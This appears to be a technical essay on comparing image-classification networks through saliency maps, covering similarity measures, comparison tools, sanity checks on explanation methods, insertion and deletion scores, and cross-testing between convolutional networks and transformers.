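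Placing two maps side by side leaves each one intact, but viewers have to remember one while looking at the other. They can easily miss small differences, and one study in the review found that people often match the wrong cells between two heatmaps. Overlaying the maps brings corresponding cells together, but the colours blend, and another study found that this made the heatmaps hard to compare. Drawing only the outlines of the two regions avoids the blending but omits the values inside them.

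Subtracting the maps gives

$$A - B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.5 \\ -0.6 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Using one colour for positive differences and another for negative ones clearly shows that the top right matters more to A and the bottom left matters more to B. The other two cells are both pale because their differences are small. The colours don't show that both networks rely heavily on the top left and neither relies much on the bottom right. L'Yi and colleagues describe this loss of context as a general weakness of showing only differences.

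One remedy is to print the difference map next to the two original maps, with all three over the same photograph. In user studies that L'Yi and colleagues cite, combined layouts made comparisons faster or more accurate. Those studies used bar charts and network diagrams, so they support the advice for saliency maps only indirectly.

### Four measures on four cells

Side-by-side figures become impractical for hundreds of images, and viewers may disagree about what counts as similar. A measure instead reduces each pair of maps to one number.

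The overlap, or intersection over union, is the area that two regions share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|R_A \cap R_B|}{|R_A \cup R_B|}$$

In the example, the regions share the top left cell and together cover three cells, so the overlap is 1/3. It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that share nothing. Overlap ignores how saliency varies within a region, and it depends on the threshold, sometimes in unexpected ways:

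| Threshold | A's region | B's region | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | All but bottom right | All but top right | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | Top half | Left half | 1/3 |
| 0.65 | Top left | Left half | 1/2 |
| 0.75 | Top left | Bottom left | 0 |

Overlap also ignores distance. Two regions that don't overlap score 0 whether they are side by side on a bird's head or in opposite corners of the picture. The earth mover's distance accounts for distance by measuring how much saliency would have to move, and how far, to turn one map into the other. It was the only measure compared in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) that did so, but it ranked models of human gaze in much the same way as several measures that ignore distance. Distance is more likely to matter in a comparison of one pair of small regions.

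The mean absolute difference needs no threshold. It averages the gaps between corresponding cells:

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.1}{4} = 0.35$$

Identical maps score 0. This measure depends on the scale, and dividing each map by its own maximum would raise the result to 0.40. The measure also makes maps with small regions look alike, because most of the image is empty in both. For example, suppose two maps of 14 by 14 cells each have four cells at 1 and the rest at 0. If none of the bright cells overlap, the mean difference is 8/196, or about 0.04, which makes the two maps far more alike by this measure than A and B.

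Rank correlation compares only the order of the cells. From most to least salient, the cells of A (top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right) have ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the same cells of B have ranks 2, 4, 1 and 3. The rank differences $d$ are 1, 2, 2 and 1, apart from their signs, so with $n = 4$ cells

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 10}{4 \times 15} = 0$$

The rank correlation is 1 if two maps rank their values in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and 0 if there is no overall relation. It doesn't change when a map is rescaled or when the saliency is concentrated in one place without changing the order. A map with the values 0.9, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.01 has a rank correlation of 1 with A, although its region at a threshold of 0.5 is half the size of A's. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) proposes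 measuring concentration by dividing the maximum of a map by its mean. This ratio is 2 for A and 3.6 for the concentrated map.

Rank correlation also gives the order of nearly empty background cells the same weight as the order of the brightest ones. For explanation methods that produce negative values, the result depends on whether the signs are kept. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) calculates rank correlation both with and without the signs. Without them, a cell with strong evidence for a class ranks the same as one with equally strong evidence against it.

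Structural similarity (SSIM) comes from the study of image quality. It compares the average brightness of two images and the pattern of light and dark around that average:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_A\mu_B}{\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of a map, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance, which is positive when the two maps tend to be bright in the same cells. Software normally adds small constants to the formula to avoid division by zero, applies it to many small windows and averages the results. With the four cells as one window and no constants, the first factor is 1 because both maps have a mean of 0.45. The second is 0.03/0.195, so the SSIM is about 0.15, compared with 1 for identical maps.

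SSIM values are hard to compare between images. Li and colleagues used SSIM to compare their maps for AlexNet with maps of what stands out to the human eye. The score was 0.50 for a parachute against a blue sky and 0.08 for a rabbit half hidden in bushes. They attribute the difference to the rabbit's complicated surroundings. Instead of relying on raw scores, they therefore compared their method's SSIM with an older method's on the same image. Theirs was 1.7 times higher on average over 500 images. With two networks, the SSIM of a control pair on the same image could serve as the reference.

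The results for A and B are 1/3, 0.35, 0 and 0.15. The overlap indicates that the networks share part of their evidence, while the rank correlation indicates no relation, and both are correct. Choosing the measure after seeing the results would allow almost any conclusion, so it is safer to choose in advance and to report overlap at several thresholds together with a measure that needs no threshold.

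### From paired figures to CNNComparator

The earliest comparisons relied on figures alone. Yu and colleagues placed VGG-16 above AlexNet in paired rows that show what each layer retains of a photograph. In the last convolutional layer, AlexNet kept more of the unrelated background. These pictures are reconstructed from all of a layer's activity, so unlike saliency maps for a class, they show what information is still available to later layers rather than which parts of the photograph raised the class's score. Zintgraf and colleagues came closer to comparing regions in their figure of the hot-air balloon, which has one map each for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG.

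Zeng, Haleem and colleagues (2017), in *CNNComparator*, present an interactive tool for comparing two versions of one network. Their example is AlexNet after 10 and after 100 epochs, or passes through the training images, on photographs of 17 kinds of flower. The tool starts with a diagram of the network in which darker layers have changed more. A second view groups the weights of a chosen layer by how much they changed, relative to their size:

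$$d(x,y) = \frac{2\,|x-y|}{|x|+|y|}$$

A weight that grows from 0.01 to 0.03 has a relative change of 1, while one that grows from 0.50 to 0.52 has a relative change of only 0.04. A third view shows where the changes are within the layer's filters. The last view shows the two versions' class probabilities for one image side by side, along with the patches of the image that most strongly activate a chosen feature map.

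The fifth convolutional layer had changed considerably, but the largest changes in its weights seemed to be scattered at random. The patches were easier to interpret. According to Zeng and colleagues, the later version captured more detailed parts of the image and classified better overall, yet it mistook a daffodil for a buttercup. They attribute this error to the version responding mainly to yellow, the dominant colour among the buttercups. They didn't test this explanation, for example by changing the daffodil's colour.

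Zeng and colleagues limited the tool to comparing a network at two points in one training run, because weights from different random starts or designs do not correspond to each other. Outputs and regions of interest, however, can be compared between any two networks that accept the same image and share a class, whatever their weights.

### VAC-CNN and the crayfish

VAC-CNN, a tool by Xuan and colleagues, lets users choose up to 13 networks, a class and one of five explanation methods. It lists the resulting saliency maps in a table with each network's answer and confidence, and users can sort the table by accuracy. Contour lines mark levels of saliency on each map, because small differences between coloured heatmaps are hard to see. An adjustable threshold hides the weaker parts. The tool also produces a similarity matrix for each image, with one number for every pair of networks. By default,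 it calculates these numbers from the absolute differences between the maps, and SSIM is one of the alternatives.

Xuan and colleagues present the crayfish example through an invented student called Alice. She picks the class because the networks' accuracies on it vary so much. Besides AlexNet and three ResNets, she compares three small networks, ShuffleNet, SqueezeNet and MobileNet, which classify 32%, 36% and 48% of the crayfish images correctly. She sorts the Grad-CAM maps by accuracy, notices that the more accurate networks have larger regions, and checks this on more images.

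Her conclusion that networks with larger regions suit cluttered pictures is only a hypothesis. Xuan and colleagues report no region sizes, although they could have counted the pixels above the tool's threshold. The test set has 50 images per class, so AlexNet's accuracy of 14% means it classified seven crayfish images correctly. Grad-CAM may also account for part of the difference in size. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last feature maps have 7 by 7 cells in a ResNet and 13 by 13 in AlexNet, so a single bright cell covers more than three times as much of the image in a ResNet. This can't explain the whole pattern, because MobileNet also has a 7 by 7 grid. The direction of cause and effect is uncertain too. A larger region might help a network find the crayfish, or a network that fails to detect the crayfish might have a small region because it has little positive evidence to map.

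AlexNet has the smallest regions in one comparison, but three earlier studies found that its regions were larger than VGG-16's. Babiker and Goebel (2017), in *Using KL-divergence to focus Deep Visual Explanation*, found that VGG-16, the more accurate network, used a smaller area, and they concluded that greater accuracy brings better maps. They had only a few images and used their own explanation method. Li and colleagues found that AlexNet's maps included more of the surroundings, as did Yu and colleagues. The explanation methods, images and other networks differ between these studies, so settling the question would require measuring region size and accuracy with one method on many classes.

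Xuan and colleagues also tested their tool with 12 students, who rated their own knowledge of convolutional networks at a median of 2.5 out of 10. After a five-minute introduction, each student explored the tool for about half an hour, comparing at least two networks and examining one closely. The median rating was 8 out of 10 for ease of use and 6 for helpfulness. The students chose their own networks and images, and the study had no correct answers to check their conclusions against and no comparison group using another tool. It therefore indicates that beginners can operate the tool, but doesn't show whether their conclusions are correct. Xuan and colleagues call the judgment of differences "largely observation-based", and one student asked for an analysis of the maps over the whole dataset.

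*DeepCompare*, by Murugesan, Malik and colleagues, compares a convolutional network with a network of another design on film reviews, which are text and so have no image regions to compare. The accuracies were almost equal, at 76.3% and 76.5%, but the convolutional network did slightly better on negative reviews and the other on positive ones. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) works with images, and compares classes by the feature maps they activate in a network.

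*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) comes closer to the analysis the student wanted. The method uses a separate program to divide each image into named segments, then combines the saliency of each segment over many images of a class. Applied to two networks, it could show that one relies mainly on a dog's ears and the other on its collar, without anyone inspecting hundreds of maps. The results depend heavily on how well the program finds the segments, and they can hide rare cases, such as a cue that determines the classification of only a few images.

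## Is a difference between two saliency maps a difference between the networks?

If two maps are made with the same picture, class, explanation method and settings, any difference between them comes from the networks. But that difference may have nothing to do with how the networks decide, because an explanation method may work well on one architecture and badly on another, or give sharper maps for a deeper network regardless of what it has learned. Conversely, two networks that decide on different grounds can have matching maps if the method mostly traces outlines in the picture.

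### Methods that barely respond to the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tests whether a method's maps depend on what a network has learned. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and made the map again for the same image. This erases everything the network learned, so a method that explains the network's decision should give a very different map. The main test used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In one version, they randomised more of the network at each of 17 stages, working back from the output towards the image. In another, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest as trained.

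Maps made from pixel gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation follows the gradient back to the pixels but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU step. Its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random, as did those of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The researchers also tried guided backpropagation on a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, and the maps for the trained weights and for entirely random ones were virtually indistinguishable. Comparing those two networks with this method would suggest that they relied on the same regions, even though one was untrained.

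In a further test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images instead of changing the weights, so that a handwritten 0 might carry the label 7. They trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of these labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. Its gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed from those of a network trained on the true labels, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence.

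With integrated gradients, whether two maps count as similar depends on the measure. This method averages the gradients over a series of images between a baseline image and the original, then multiplies the average by the difference between those two images. The outline of a bird remained visible in the maps after several stages of randomising the network's layers, and the rank correlation of absolute values still indicated that they were similar to the original map. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline remains because the multiplication copies the picture into the map whatever the gradients are.

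Grad-CAM's success also depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as the two guided methods' maps did. So a high SSIM between two networks' Grad-CAM maps is weak evidence that the networks rely on the same regions.

Failing the test does not prove that a method ignores the weights in general. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites later work that attributes some failures to the combination of method, task and network design. A convolutional network with random weights still slides filters over the image, so it still responds to edges, and an image of a white digit on a black background contains little else. The trained and the random network might therefore depend on the same pixels. Even then, the map would not help distinguish those two networks on that image.

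A later test gave a different result for the guided methods. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, applied seven methods to five convolutional networks and 900 ImageNet images, randomising one layer at a time. They subtracted the SSIM between the old and new maps from 1, averaged the result over all layers and images, and counted an average of 0.01 as a pass. All seven methods passed, including both guided ones, but the seven did not include Grad-CAM on its own. Sriram and Conati also report that the lead researcher of the 2018 tests referred them to a 2020 paper reporting that the original code for the guided methods was flawed.

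The flaw may explain part of the disagreement, but the pass mark is also very low. A method would pass on VGG16, which has 13 layers to randomise, if randomising one layer lowered the SSIM to 0.87 and randomising any of the other twelve changed nothing. The guided methods also responded much less to some networks than to others, and scored lowest on VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet50. A guided method used to compare ResNet50 with Inception v3 would therefore be more sensitive to one network than to the other.

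A high score does not prove that a method is good either. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the image, reached the maximum of 1.0 on ResNet50. If LIME alters the copies at random, its map may also change between two runs on the same network. Running it twice on the original network would show how much of the score comes from this randomness.

### Maps that barely respond to the class

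A map can depend on the network and still look the same for every class. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (*CASE*, 2025) tested this on 1,000 random ImageNet images per network, keeping only those that the network classified correctly. For each image, they made one map for the network's top class and one for its second choice, then calculated what share of the most salient 5% of pixels the two maps had in common. A saliency method passed if the median share was significantly below 50%.

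| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

All six methods combine feature maps into a coarse map and differ mainly in the weights they use. Grad-CAM's p-values on ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were 1, which means the overlaps tended to be above half. Suppose ResNet-50 classifies an image as "flamingo", VGG-19 classifies it as "crane", and both Grad-CAM maps lie on the bird. If each network's map lies on the bird for either class, it doesn't show why the network chose its class, so we can't conclude from the maps that the networks use the same evidence and rank the classes differently.

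A network's second choice often resembles its first, and the same features may support both, as with the three kinds of elephant in AlexNet, so the maps for the two classes can overlap heavily without any fault in the method. Comparing the overlap for similar classes with the overlap for unrelated ones would help to show whether it comes from shared features or from a method that ignores the class.

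CASE, the method that Williamson and colleagues propose, removes the shared evidence on purpose. Let $g$ be the gradient of the class score over the feature maps, and $r$ the average of the same gradient for three rival classes, the ones that the network most often confuses with this one. CASE subtracts the part of $g$ that points in the same direction as $r$:

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot r}{r \cdot r}\, r$$

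The dot means multiplying two gradients value by value and adding up the results. For example, if $g = (3, 1)$ and $r = (1, 1)$, then $g \cdot r$ is 4 and $r \cdot r$ is 2, so CASE subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1). The second feature supported the class but supported the rivals just as much, and now counts against the class. CASE therefore maps what separates a class from its rivals, while Grad-CAM maps what supports the class. CASE was built to produce low overlap, so passing the test is not independent evidence that its maps are more accurate.

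Williamson and colleagues also hid the top 5% of pixels and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On VGG-19, it fell by an average of 0.132 with CASE and 0.154 with LayerCAM, although LayerCAM had failed the class test on that network. The pixels that distinguish a class aren't necessarily the ones that its score depends on most. Each network has its own list of confused classes. If we compare two networks with CASE without using the same list for both, the maps may differ because CASE subtracted different classes.

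### Methods that work better on one network than on another

Hiding pixels and watching the confidence is also the basis of insertion and deletion scores, which measure how well a map identifies what a network depends on. Let $I$ be the original image, $\tilde I$ the baseline image, and $M_t$ a mask that is 1 for the most salient share $t/T$ of the pixels and 0 elsewhere. The insertion test shows the network the images

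$$x_t = M_t \odot I + (1 - M_t) \odot \tilde I$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The sequence begins with the baseline image at $t = 0$ and ends with the original at $t = T$. The insertion score is the area under the curve of the network's confidence $f_c$ in the class:

$$\text{insertion} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{f_c(x_t) + f_c(x_{t+1})}{2}$$

The deletion test swaps $I$ and $\tilde I$, so it begins with the original and removes the most salient pixels first. A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. With four steps, a network's confidence might change like this:

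| Share of pixels revealed or removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, insertion | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Confidence, deletion | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The averages over the four insertion steps are 0.35, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90, and their mean, the insertion score, is 0.70. The averages over the four deletion steps are 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, so the deletion score is 0.275.

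Networks differ in how confident they are on ordinary images, so their raw scores aren't directly comparable. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) therefore rescales each score $s$ to $(s-b)/(t-b)$, where $t$ is the network's average confidence on original images and $b$ is its average confidence on fully blurred ones. If these averages are 0.9 and 0.1, the scores in the example become 0.75 and 0.22. A rescaled score can exceed 1, because a network is sometimes more confident about a partly hidden image than about the whole one.

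Jiang and colleagues computed these scores for iGOS++ and Score-CAM on the first 5,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. The table gives the results for four networks, each tested on its own maps. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network with some design ideas taken from transformers, and LeViT-256 is a transformer trained partly to imitate a convolutional network.

| Network | Insertion, iGOS++ | Insertion, Score-CAM | Deletion, iGOS++ | Deletion, Score-CAM |
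|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.944 | 0.742 | 0.111 | 0.139 |
| ResNet50 | 0.926 | 0.752 | 0.125 | 0.179 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.947 | 0.632 | 0.151 | 0.412 |
| LeViT-256 | 0.974 | 0.781 | 0.117 | 0.433 |

On most of the networks in the study, the insertion score was about 0.9 to 0.97 for iGOS++ and 0.63 to 0.78 for Score-CAM. A few iGOS++ scores were above 1. The difference between networks matters more here than the difference between methods. By deletion score, Score-CAM is nearly as good as iGOS++ on VGG19 and far worse on ConvNeXt-T. Using Score-CAM to compare those two networks would mean comparing a fairly accurate map with a poor one, and part of any difference between the maps would come from Score-CAM's failure on ConvNeXt-T.

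The network itself could also cause a high deletion score, since a network that can identify an object from several separate parts stays confident when one of them is removed. The iGOS++ scores are evidence against this explanation for LeViT-256. Removing the pixels that iGOS++ marked lowered the deletion score to 0.117, so the network does depend on particular pixels, which Score-CAM largely missed. Jiang and colleagues likewise suspect that Score-CAM highlights irrelevant areas on this network. Insertion scores alone would not have revealed the problem, because LeViT-256 has the highest Score-CAM insertion score of the eight networks they tested with that method.

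iGOS++ optimizes its mask for almost exactly what the two tests measure, which partly explains its lead over Score-CAM. The scores also depend on the baseline image. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the blurred baseline with a uniform grey one, the iGOS++ insertion score fell from 0.944 to 0.617 on VGG19 and from 0.947 to 0.683 on ConvNeXt-T. The baseline also affects how many patches a network seems to need. Chaszczewicz notes that many measures of saliency maps have been found unreliable, so a good score is better treated as a minimum requirement than as proof that a map is correct.

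### Layer resolution and network depth

All six methods passed the class test on DenseNet-201, while on every other network at least two failed or came close to it. Williamson and colleagues first suspected that something about DenseNet-201's design was special. They retrained it from five random seeds on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and every method passed each time. They then repeated the ImageNet test, taking the maps from the normalisation layer just before the classifier instead of the last convolutional layer. Four of the six methods now failed, including Grad-CAM, and only Score-CAM and CASE still passed.

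The network and its answers were the same in both tests, so the choice of layer alone reversed the result. DenseNet's design may explain this. Each layer adds a few feature maps to those it receives, and the last convolutional layer of DenseNet-201 supplies only 32 of the 1,920 that reach the classifier. A saliency map from that layer therefore leaves out most of what the decision depends on. The last convolutional layer is the usual choice for both DenseNet and VGG, but it plays quite a different role in each.

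Pixel gradients don't require choosing a layer, but a network's design can still affect how sharp its maps are. *Boosted W/Z Tagging with Jet Charge and Deep Learning* compares two networks that identify whether a jet, a spray of smaller particles, came from a positive W boson, a negative W boson or a Z boson. Each pixel of the input image has a value for momentum and a value for electric charge. The simpler network passes both through the same three convolutional layers. The other has a separate branch for each, with up to eight convolutional layers for momentum.

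The deeper network had smaller regions of interest than the simpler one in gradient maps of nine negative W jets that both had classified correctly. The researchers took this as a sign that the deeper network could resolve finer detail, which might explain why it performed better on most tasks. Across all three classes, it classified 73.2% of test jets correctly, compared with 72.0% for the simpler network.

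Nine images of one class are too few to support this. The test set held about 40,000 negative W jets, and the researchers could have measured how concentrated every map was, for instance by dividing its maximum by its mean. The accuracies don't fit the explanation well either. When the researchers trained both designs only to tell negative from positive W bosons, the deeper one was slightly less accurate (80.0% against 80.4%).

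The designs differ in filter size as well as depth. The filters in the first layer cover 6 by 6 pixels in the simpler network and 3 by 3 in the deeper one. A single active cell in that layer passes its gradient back to 36 pixels in the simpler network and 9 in the deeper one, so the wider filters could blur the map whatever the network has learned. Mapping the same jets with random weights in both networks would test this. If the deeper network's maps were already sharper before training, their sharpness would be weak evidence of what it had learned to detect.

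### Controls for comparing two networks by their maps

Five controls deal with most of these problems:

1. Use two unlike explanation methods on both networks, such as Grad-CAM and iGOS++. Two closely related methods add little. Across the five networks of Sriram and Conati, integrated gradients and a method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel values ranked the networks in exactly the same order of sensitivity. A difference that appears with only one of two unlike methods may come from that method.

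2. Calculate insertion and deletion scores for each network on its own maps, with the same baseline image. If one network's maps score much worse, as ConvNeXt-T's do with Score-CAM, the method isn't suitable for the comparison.

3. Make the same maps for a copy of each network with random weights. The similarity between the trained and the random network's maps shows how much the picture and the design contribute without any learning.

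4. Include a control pair. Jiang and colleagues trained several of their designs three times from different random seeds for this kind of check. Suppose that the regions of A and B have an average overlap of 0.45, and those of A and its random copy 0.30. If two copies of A trained from different seeds overlap by 0.50, A and B are almost as alike as two networks of one design, and there is little difference left to explain. If the copies overlap by 0.80, the difference between A and B is well beyond chance.

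5. Use many images, drawn at random from those that both networks get right, those that only one gets right and those that both get wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that networks of every type sometimes behave like those of another type on a particular image, and that the differences between types emerge only over a large set. With a few chosen images, it would be possible to illustrate almost any difference between two networks, including one that reverses on the rest of the set.

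## Can one network recognise an image from the region the other relies on?

Two networks' regions of interest can share few pixels even when each network could recognise the image from the other's region. For example, if one region covers a flamingo's head and the other its legs, both networks might recognise the bird from either part. Cross-testing checks this by showing one network only the region that a saliency map marks as important for another. Jiang and colleagues presented the method at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2024 and applied it to 19 convolutional networks and transformers.

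### How cross-testing works

Let network A supply the map and network B take the test.

1. Make a saliency map of the image for A. Jiang and colleagues used iGOS++ with 28 by 28 cells, the finest grid on which it worked consistently well for different networks.
2. Run the insertion test on B with A's map, so that A's most salient pixels appear first on a blurred copy of the image.
3. Average B's scores over the same 5,000 ImageNet images as before, and rescale the result by B's own confidence on original and fully blurred images.

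With 19 networks, there are 342 ordered pairs, plus 19 tests of a network on its own maps. Each pair must be tested in both orders because network B may recognise images from network A's regions even if A cannot recognise them from B's.

A high score means that A's region is enough for B to recognise the image, but not that B relies on that region when the whole image is visible. A network that normally uses the flamingo's legs may still recognise the bird from its head. The score averages confidence over many steps, so it can't establish the share of images on which the models agree, although Jiang and colleagues infer from typical scores of about 0.8 that this share is less than 90%.

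### VGG19 and ConvNeXt-T

VGG19 is an older convolutional network with an ImageNet accuracy of 74.5%, and ConvNeXt-T is a newer one with 82.1%. Their scores on each other's regions are far from symmetrical:

| Network tested | On VGG19's regions | On ConvNeXt-T's regions |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.944 | 0.651 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.823 | 0.947 |

(The published table heads its columns "Del", for deletion, but its caption identifies the values as insertion scores.)

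Some loss is normal even between networks with the same architecture. When Jiang and colleagues cross-tested ResNet50s trained from different random seeds, the average score was 0.885. They did not run this control for VGG19 or ConvNeXt-T. By this rough standard, ConvNeXt-T does fairly well on VGG19's regions, but VGG19 does badly on ConvNeXt-T's.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that older convolutional networks use fewer features, which are probably a subset of those that newer networks use. Suppose VGG19 can recognise a spoonbill only by its beak, while ConvNeXt-T can use the beak, the wings or the legs. Both networks could then recognise the bird from VGG19's region, but ConvNeXt-T's region might leave out the beak, which VGG19 needs. In one of the paper's spoonbill pictures, most of the other networks classified the bird confidently from VGG19's region.

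Another possibility is that newer networks tolerate hidden pixels better. VGG19's confidence may fall because a partly blurred image is unusual, regardless of what the sharp patches contain. VGG19's high score on its own maps would not rule this out, because iGOS++ adjusts each map until the network is confident about the partly blurred image.

Convolutional networks can react to hidden pixels in this way. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels and found that ResNet-50 quickly changed its predictions, even when the least relevant patches were removed first. With half of each image hidden at random, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". Retraining the network on images with half of the patches missing greatly reduced the problem. They report similar conclusions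 for other ways of filling the hidden patches.

They also ran their own cross-test, with better controls. They hid the patches that LIME marked as most important and counted how often a network changed its answer. The maps came from the network itself, a copy trained with another seed, a network of the other design, or a random generator. For ResNet-50, all four kinds of map changed the answers at about the same rate, so the test did not show which regions mattered. LIME also hides patches to make its maps, so the maps may have been as unreliable as the test.

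For ViT-S, a vision transformer, its own maps changed the most answers, followed by its copy's maps. ResNet-50's maps and the random maps changed few. Jain and colleagues removed patches from the transformer's input altogether, which isn't possible with a convolutional network such as ConvNeXt-T. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that ConvNeXt-T tolerates hidden pixels better than VGG19 does.

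### Fewer features or less tolerance?

Changing the baseline image helps to separate the two explanations, because the fill has no bearing on which features a network has learned. Jiang and colleagues found that uniform grey lowers the iGOS++ cross-testing scores as well as each network's score on its own maps:

| Test | Blurred | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 on its own regions | 0.944 | 0.617 |
| ConvNeXt-T on VGG19's regions | 0.823 | 0.709 |
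| VGG19 on ConvNeXt-T's regions | 0.651 | 0.317 |
| ConvNeXt-T on its own regions | 0.947 | 0.683 |

When the rest of the image is replaced with grey, ConvNeXt-T does better than VGG19 on VGG19's regions. The features in those regions can't easily explain this, since VGG19 should be able to use them at least as well, but it would make sense if grey areas disrupt VGG19's predictions more. Tolerance of the altered areas therefore matters a great deal in the grey test, and may account for part of the asymmetry in the blurred test.

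Jiang and colleagues also cross-tested eight of the networks with Score-CAM maps, again on a rescaled range. The rows below are ordered by how well the maps worked for the six networks other than VGG19 and ConvNeXt-T. The last column gives the average score for those six networks.

| Source of the map | VGG19 | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T's lead | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.742 | 0.752 | 0.010 | 0.769 |
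| ResNet50 | 0.732 | 0.748 | 0.016 | 0.764 |
| Swin-T | 0.673 | 0.723 | 0.050 | 0.723 |
| DeiT-S-distilled | 0.634 | 0.693 | 0.059 | 0.700 |
| LeViT-256 | 0.626 | 0.698 | 0.072 | 0.693 |
| DeiT-S | 0.608 | 0.684 | 0.076 | 0.680 |
| Nest-T | 0.568 | 0.675 | 0.107 | 0.672 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.517 | 0.632 | 0.115 | 0.622 |

ConvNeXt-T scores 0.752 on VGG19's maps and 0.632 on its own. It can't depend more on VGG19's evidence than on its own, so this is a further sign that Score-CAM works badly on ConvNeXt-T. All eight networks score lowest on ConvNeXt-T's maps, and none scores higher on any other network's maps than on VGG19's. Much of the asymmetry in this table therefore comes from differences in map quality.

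ConvNeXt-T's lead over VGG19 also grows steadily as the maps get worse for the other networks. A poor map reveals the useful parts of the image late, so the network being tested has to classify many images that are mostly blur. Either better tolerance of blur or the ability to use more kinds of feature would produce this pattern. The Score-CAM results don't distinguish between these explanations, so they aren't independent support for the claim about subsets.

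One result suggests that tolerance of hidden pixels is not the whole explanation. With iGOS++ and blurred images, VGG19 scores lower than every other network on the regions of all 14 transformers and ConvNeXt variants. But it scores 0.863 on ResNet50's regions, above ConvNeXt-T (0.821) and the transformer Swin-T (0.818), which low tolerance alone would not explain. VGG19 and ResNet50 may well share features that the newer networks use less. Alternatively, a map made for one network with low tolerance might suit another such network, because iGOS++ has to find a pattern of hidden pixels that disturbs the first one little. When the hidden pixels are grey instead of blurred, VGG19 loses its advantage on ResNet50's regions, scoring 0.529 against ConvNeXt-T's 0.709.

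The deletion scores can also be used to check whether VGG19's features are a subset of ConvNeXt-T's. If they were, removing VGG19's region should leave ConvNeXt-T with other features to use, while removing ConvNeXt-T's region should leave VGG19 with very little. ConvNeXt-T should therefore keep more of its confidence. Its deletion score rises by 0.086, from 0.151 on its own maps to 0.237 on VGG19's. VGG19's score rises by 0.080, from 0.111 on its own maps to 0.191 on ConvNeXt-T's. The two rises are almost equal, which gives the subset claim little support.

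Training also affects the scores. ResNet50-C2 has the same basic design as ResNet50 but was trained with more modern data augmentation (altered copies of the training images). It scores higher than ResNet50 on ConvNeXt-T's regions (0.772 against 0.719) but slightly lower on VGG19's regions (0.863 against 0.880). Greater tolerance alone should have raised both scores, so the new training probably also changed which features the network uses.

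A more direct test would be to retrain VGG19 on images with hidden patches, as Jain and colleagues did with their ResNet, and then repeat the cross-test. If VGG19's score on ConvNeXt-T's regions rose close to its score on its own regions, low tolerance of hidden patches would explain most of the original gap. The test should also include random regions, since Jiang and colleagues report no score for them. Without one, it's unclear how much of VGG19's 0.651 comes from the choice of region and how much from simply revealing more and more of the image.

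### Families of networks

Jiang and colleagues used the insertion scores to place all 19 networks on a plane, with similar networks close together. They identified five groups: older convolutional networks (VGG19 and ResNet50), newer ResNet50s with modern data augmentation, ConvNeXt variants, ordinary transformers, and distilled transformers. The distilled transformers were trained to imitate the outputs of a convolutional network.

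The groups depend on both directions of each test. ConvNeXt-T scores 0.797 on the regions of ConvNeXt-T-3, a close relative with smaller filters, and 0.823 on VGG19's, which alone would make VGG19 seem the closer relative. In the opposite direction, ConvNeXt-T-3 scores 0.767 on ConvNeXt-T's regions and VGG19 scores only 0.651. Averaging the two directions puts the two ConvNeXts closer together, at 0.782, than ConvNeXt-T and VGG19, at 0.737.

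Score-CAM gave similar groups, except that LeViT-256 was far from the other distilled transformer. This may only be because Score-CAM works badly on LeViT-256.

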